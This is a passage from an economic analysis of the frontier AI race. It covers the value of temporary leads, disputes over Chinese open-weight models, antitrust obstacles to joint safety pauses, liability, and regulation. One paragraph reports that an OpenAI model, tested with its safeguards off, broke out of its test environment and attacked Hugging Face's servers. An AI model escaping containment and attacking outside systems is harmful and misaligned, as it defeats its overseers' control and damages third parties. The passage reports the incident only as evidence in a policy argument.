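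He forecast that the AI market would become less competitive. That forecast would be wrong if developers without their own cloud business kept building frontier models and earning money from them. Anthropic's growth since he wrote counts against the forecast, but Anthropic depends on Google for chips and cloud services, which is the kind of weakness he had in mind.

Neither report covers how competition policy would affect the race itself. In the raffle-like contest described earlier, going from three equal developers to four raises total spending from two-thirds of the prize's value to three-quarters. Total spending would fall only if the fourth developer's entry cut the value of the prize by more than a ninth.

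### Limits on copying and the length of the lead

A government can lengthen leads by making copying harder. It could punish distillation, for example, or stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The effect depends on what else would end the lead. Suppose a lead earns $4 billion a year, the interest rate is 10%, and another closed model overtakes the leader every six months on average. Open-weight models can also end the profit by catching up, and the two rates add together:

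| Average time until open-weight models catch up | Average lead | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 months | $0.8 billion |
| 9 months | 3.6 months | $1.2 billion |
| Never | 6 months | $1.9 billion |

More than doubling the time open-weight models need to catch up raises the value of a lead by only about half, because closed rivals are still close behind. The longer lead would have mixed effects on safety. A month of testing would use up a smaller share of it, but developers would also spend more on speed because the lead would be worth more.

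Competition for temporary monopoly profits is the economic background to a dispute that began in July 2026. According to 心怡, who cites Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of Chinese open-weight models and asked for help holding back these rivals. On the same day, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block the models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter in favour of open weights. The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed within a day and Google soon after, and the list reached 77 names in three days.

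Each side had a commercial interest in its position:

| Who | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Warned about Chinese open-weight models | They sell closed models, and can charge less once open ones catch up |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | Opposed early restrictions | They sell chips and cloud services, and cheaper models mean more use of both |
| Start-ups | Opposed a block on Chinese models | Many build products on AI models and want them to be cheap |

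According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter's signers argued that open weights strengthen competition and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They admitted "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after its release or easily trace modified copies. But they thought defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the law to deal only with unlawful uses of it. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports their warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI.

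An incident that month supports the point about defenders. During an internal test with its safeguards off, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 心怡 reports that safety limits stopped American commercial models from helping to analyse the attack, so the investigators used a local copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. An American open-weight model of similar ability might have worked as well, so the incident is better evidence for open-weight models than for Chinese models.

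If the American government worried only about Chinese models, it could keep them out of its own contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models instead. The ban would slightly lengthen closed developers' leads, but good American open models would shorten them again.

A company's warning about a rival's model may be true even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it. One test of a proposed restriction is whether it would also apply to an American open-weight model of the same ability. A model's country of origin hardly matters to the risk that criminals will misuse it. Origin matters a great deal if the danger is hidden sabotage or dependence on a foreign supplier, but the remedy for those is a trusted open model, which closed developers would still have to compete with.

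### Slowing down together

A developer that slows down alone bears nearly all of the loss from the delay, because its rivals keep moving. Anthropic has accepted some of that loss. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei called this a substantial delay when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. The delay suggests that a developer will sometimes give up weeks even if its rivals don't, though outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun.

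Developers would want an agreement for a longer pause, but American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. The earlier Cournot example shows why. Three developers that each spend $81 million a month on training make no profit. If they agree to spend only $60 million each, each makes $21 million a month, while customers pay the same price and wait longer for better models. A court would see these same effects whether the developers' motive was safety or profit.

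Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might be illegal. Under the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons, and they could treat a joint pause as one of these. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

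Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit:

- If each decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small, because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
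- If they sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is high.

Commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

This problem became public in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. For the second, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to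 wait for a waiver. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies were already cooperating.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The case will depend largely on whether the court treats the essay and the approving replies as an agreement or as separate opinions.

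Some members of Congress support an antitrust exemption for AI companies, and senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that he would never agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude. The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called it "a ruse".

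Most of the antitrust experts on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for safety agreements but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of industries that had set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the agencies have the legal power or the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber, a business group, chose the panel and published quotations rather than a count, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

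The agencies could give such guidance in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it plans to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department quickly issued several to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ProMarket. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance for competitors who work together, after the Biden administration withdrew the old guidelines, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

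Antitrust guidance would help most with sharing information about dangers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. Fear of antitrust law may be one reason they left out unreleased models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Guidance would do less for a joint pause. As Felstead points out, state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Private customers can also sue, as the four subscribers did.

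### Rules that bind every developer

A law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law instead of colluding. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term.

A developer also loses much less by delaying under a common testing rule, because it keeps its lead if its rivals have to wait too. A voluntary agreement has the same effect only if each company trusts the others. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

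*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a binding law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The evaluators could make a shared limit easier to keep, because a developer is more willing to hold back if it would soon learn that a rival had sped up.

As a small first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. If it trained such a model every four months, the wait would keep its newest model out of that research about an eighth of the time.

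Liability raises the cost of speed in a different way, by giving a developer a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. In the earlier example, where an accident would cost the developer $10 billion, a month of testing had to lower the chance of one by 3.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If courts made the developer pay $30 billion, a reduction of 1.1 points would be enough. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable even when they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

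Regulation can also protect the companies it covers from competition. In the Cournot example, four developers earn about $52 million a month each before training. If training costs $50 million, all four survive with about $2 million each. If a safety rule adds $5 million to everyone's costs, all four would lose money, so one leaves. Each of the other three then makes $26 million after paying for training and compliance. The rule may still be worth having, but the example shows why officials are suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. A government could reduce this effect by paying for part of the testing or applying the rule only to the most capable models.

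Foreign developers limit what national rules can do. Suppose the leading American developer is four months ahead of its American rival and eight months ahead of a Chinese one. A rule that delayed both American companies once, by up to four months, would not shorten the leader's lead over its nearest rival, because the Chinese developer would be no closer to it than the American rival. But a rule that slowed American progress by 10% would let the Chinese developer gain 1.2 months every year. It would catch up with the American rival in a little over three years, and after that the leader's lead would shrink.

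The Chinese developer would slow down too if much of its progress came from copying American models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. One is export controls on chips, which would make the advantage last longer but might also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei's third step requires.

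### Whether AI research is too fast or too slow

Economists test whether firms do too much research by comparing what an innovator gains with what society gains. Suppose a developer can spend $2 billion to finish a model four months earlier, with these results:

| | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from new uses of AI | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit taken from rivals | $2 billion | – |
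| Benefit to customers beyond the price they pay | – | $2 billion |
| Value of what other developers learn | – | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |

Two-thirds of the developer's gain comes from taking business from rivals, but society still gains slightly more than the developer does, so developers would do too little research of this kind.

The table leaves out accidents. Suppose finishing four months earlier also raises the chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. If the chance rises by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, society gains less than the developer and the incentive becomes too strong. If it rises by more than 0.15 points, society would be better off without the project, but the developer would still go ahead. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so people who agree on the economics can still disagree about whether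 AI research is too fast.

To apply the test to real developers, researchers would need to know:

- how much of a new model's profit comes from customers who would otherwise have used a rival's model. Billing records from companies that buy from several developers would help.
- how much customers would pay rather than wait a few months for the new model.
- how much sooner rivals improve because they can study it.
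- how much an earlier release raises the chance of serious harm, and how much safety research could have lowered it in the extra time.

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the benefit of their innovations, which suggests that firms usually do too little research. But that average leaves out business stealing and the risk of a catastrophe. In AI, short leads and fast copying may also cause developers to do too little research. The hope of a permanent lead may instead cause them to do too much, because it can make them spend far more than a temporary lead is worth.

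Developers can spend too much on making AI models more capable while doing too little safety research. This is because a method that makes models safer can help every developer and protect people who never use them, yet win few customers from rivals. When this happens, a government could pay for safety research and have developers share the results, without first deciding how fast AI as a whole should advance.
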